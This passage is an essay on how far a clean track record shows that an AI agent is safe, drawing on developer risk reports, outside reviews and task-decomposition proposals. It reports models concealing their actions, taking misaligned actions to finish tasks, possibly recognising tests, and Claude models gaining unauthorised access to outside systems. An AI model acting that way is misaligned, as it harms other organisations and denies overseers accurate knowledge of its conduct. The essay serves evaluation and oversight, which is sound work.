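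An experiment can sometimes combine real consequences with repetition. In Project Deal, Anthropic had agents buy and sell its employees' belongings in a Slack channel, without consulting the owners once trading began. It ran the market four times in parallel, and employees exchanged goods according to only one run. Two of the runs assigned models to people at random, so differences between models were less likely to reflect differences between people. This design is feasible for trades that take a few messages, but not for running a small firm for six weeks, because the firm would have to honour the contracts made in all four versions.

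### Developers' own use of their agents

Much larger histories exist inside AI companies, whose staff use agents every day. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. It examined risks from *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses such experience as part of an argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One of its eight main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four kinds of evidence:

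- experience with its earlier models;
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial;
- the specific processes used to train the current models;
- tests of the current models' alignment.

Anthropic considers that each of these makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Reaching "very unlikely" requires combining them, and how much that helps depends on whether they could all miss the same problem. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and two checks would each catch such a flaw 80% of the time. If the checks miss flaws independently, two clean results reduce that chance to about 1%. If they always miss the same flaws, the chance is about 5% after the first clean result and the second doesn't lower it. Past behaviour and alignment tests may well share a weakness, since both rely on someone seeing the misalignment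 in what a model does.

Experience with earlier models is also experience with different systems. The limitations Anthropic lists in the report include that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because training had made them trustworthy or safeguards would stop them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led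 them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

### What a clean history leaves open

An agent may have caused no disaster because it had no tendency to, because it wasn't capable of it, or because something stopped it. The history looks the same in each case, but the implications for the future are different. If the small firm's assistant has never emptied the bank account, that may be because it never had the password. In that case, an owner who gives it the password because of its clean history removes the restriction that prevented the loss.

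Limited capability is a particularly short-lived reason for confidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on it when assessing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But METR, which had extensive private data this time, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. That threshold doesn't measure the ability to cause harm unnoticed, but the two abilities are likely to grow together. The review appeared nearly four months after the date it assessed, which is a long time when the evidence depends on what models can't yet do.

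How much a clean record reassures us also depends on the kind of harm. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that evidence about its models gave strong reassurance about harms that would require long, reliable execution without detection, and less about harms from a single action. If each improper act has a 5% chance of coming to light, a single act has a 95% chance of staying hidden, but a scheme that takes 100 of them has only a 0.6% chance, assuming the chances are independent. Years of clean accounts are good evidence that the assistant isn't regularly overpaying a supplier, but much weaker evidence that it would never make one ruinous transfer.

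A record without a catastrophe may still contain smaller warnings. In another risk assessment, Anthropic reported seeing a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and rare cases in which earlier versions of the model actively concealed what they had done. It still rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than before. That rating may have been fair, but a summary of the record as "no serious harm" would have left out the evidence most useful for predicting future harm.

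Finally, a record can leave out incidents because the search for them was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests from one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering material to share with METR.

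Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The large number of transcripts is reassuring only if the search rarely misses incidents, and finding all four known incidents rules out only miss rates above about 53%. Planting many artificial incidents among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of the miss rate.

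The fourth case came to light because Anthropic was preparing evidence for outsiders, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access. Five days before METR's October review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Such a team can look for cases that the developer left out, which a reader of a finished report cannot do.

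### Dividing the work until someone can check it

If a record of the whole job will always be thin, an owner could build records for its parts instead. Tomašev and colleagues propose *contract-first decomposition*, a rule under which a delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps dividing the task until each part can be verified with available checks, such as automated tests or formal proofs.

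Each part then gets a written specification of roles, resource limits, how often to report progress, and what proof of ability the agent must provide. Some parts may go to people, either because no agent is reliable enough or because the work needs human judgment. Tomašev and colleagues propose this design but don't test it, so its value depends on how well real work can be split this way.

The small firm's work divides unevenly:

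| Part of the assistant's work | Possible check | Resulting record |
|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices | A program compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note | Large and cheap |
| Placing purchase orders | A program checks the item, quantity, price and spending limit | Large and cheap |
| Comparing suppliers' quotes | The owner redoes a random sample | Moderate |
| Shortlisting job applicants | A second person applies the written requirements | Small, and limited to what the owner wrote down |
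| Choosing what matters most this week | Nobody has an agreed answer | A list of decisions, with no meaningful failure rate |
| Responding when a supplier goes bankrupt | Later events, which have many causes | A few individual cases |

If the firm receives 40 invoices a week and the assistant pays all of them correctly for 50 weeks, its error rate on invoices is probably below 0.15%. A year of weekly projects without an error would only put the bound at 6%. The owner could also give an invoice agent far narrower permissions, since it doesn't need to write to job applicants.

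Further down the table, splitting the work into more parts doesn't help. An owner can split "find a good welder" into posting an advertisement, confirming certificates and telephoning referees, and check each of these. But an applicant could pass every check and still be a bad welder, or work badly with everyone else in the workshop. None of the parts tests whether the applicant would be a good hire, so either the owner has to judge that or it gets left out of the specification. Leaving it out is worse, because the assistant would then build an excellent record that only shows it can find welders with the right paperwork.

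### Errors that no part contains

Even perfectly checkable parts can make an unreliable whole. If a project has ten parts, each with a 99% chance of success, and failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. For the whole project to succeed 99% of the time, each part would have to succeed 99.9% of the time. If failures tend to happen together, the same ten parts could do better than 90%, up to a maximum of 99% if they always failed on the same projects.

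Checks between the parts can recover much of this loss. If a check catches 80% of the errors in each part and someone corrects them before the next part begins, the failure rate per part falls to 0.2%, and the whole project succeeds about 98% of the time. This is an advantage of dividing the work, since an agent that works straight through may build on an early mistake for days.

But the calculation assumes that the ten parts are the right ones and fit together. Suppose the assistant compares quotes correctly, orders from the cheapest supplier, confirms delivery and pays the invoice. All four parts are recorded as successes, but the steel arrives a week after the workshop needed it because none of them included checking the production schedule. The task can also fail if one part produces a price per kilogram and the next treats it as a price per sheet.

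In Project Vend, a product engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The chief executive agent found a wholesale range of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, chose the midpoint of $0.65, and correctly calculated that 400 pounds would cost $260. A checker would have passed the research and the arithmetic. But a 1958 US law prohibits this kind of contract for onions, and the deal stopped only because another employee knew about the law.

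Neither of the two agents saw a problem, and Anthropic notes that they shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. If a firm has one copy of a model divide the work and another copy review the division, it should expect both to miss some of the same things.

To measure errors between parts, the owner also has to label whole projects. Suppose 5% of projects fail because of how the assistant chose or joined the parts. The overall success rate drops from about 90% to 86%, while each part's record stays at 99%. The owner would need about 370 projects, or seven years of weekly work, to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. Dividing the job therefore doesn't fix the shortage of cases for the errors that are hardest to see. The owner can still review each plan for omissions before work starts, but this takes judgment and doesn't produce a failure rate.

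### Whether to accept a narrower agent

A firm could replace the general assistant with several narrow agents and have people choose the tasks and connect the results. Each agent can build a record within months, and one agent can lose a permission without stopping the others' work. This arrangement also gives insurers the defined roles that Xu and colleagues ask for. Tomašev and colleagues expect a delegator to match narrow tasks to suitable agents more reliably than it matches general requests. Project Vend offers some support, as Anthropic thinks the merchandise agent did well partly because its role was clearly separate from the shopkeeper's.

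Splitting the work this way gives the owner back much of what the assistant was supposed to take over, because someone has to write the specifications, arrange the checks and handle any work that no agent covers. Tomašev and colleagues call the total effort of negotiating, specifying and verifying *delegation overhead*, and accept that for short, low-risk tasks it can exceed the value of the task. They also regard fixed plans as inadequate for long or uncertain work, where prices change, services fail and the delegator may change the goal. For example, a narrow agent for purchase orders will keep ordering steel correctly after the firm has lost the contract that required it.

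Narrow roles can also make harm harder to recognise. People who accept an authority have what organisational theorists call a *zone of indifference*, a range of instructions they carry out without question. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a small misunderstanding can pass down a chain of agents because each instruction looks harmless by itself. An assistant that had read all of the firm's correspondence would at least have had the information to object.

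The decision depends mostly on how often the work recurs. Suppose the owner spends ten hours setting up automatic checks for invoices, and this saves two hours a week of checking 40 invoices by hand. The owner recovers the ten hours in five weeks. If ten hours spent dividing up recruitment saves two hours per vacancy, and the firm fills two vacancies a year, recovering the time takes two and a half years, and by then the firm may need different skills. The owner would do better to keep making the final hiring choice personally.

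A larger company might reasonably decide otherwise. If it fills 500 similar vacancies a year, it can divide the work, follow up every hire and eventually learn whether its checks predict who does the job well. This makes the task closer to a bounded domain for that company than for the workshop. A small firm could get some of this evidence from a supplier that serves many similar firms, provided the supplier logs the same parts of the work in the same way and follows up each hire.
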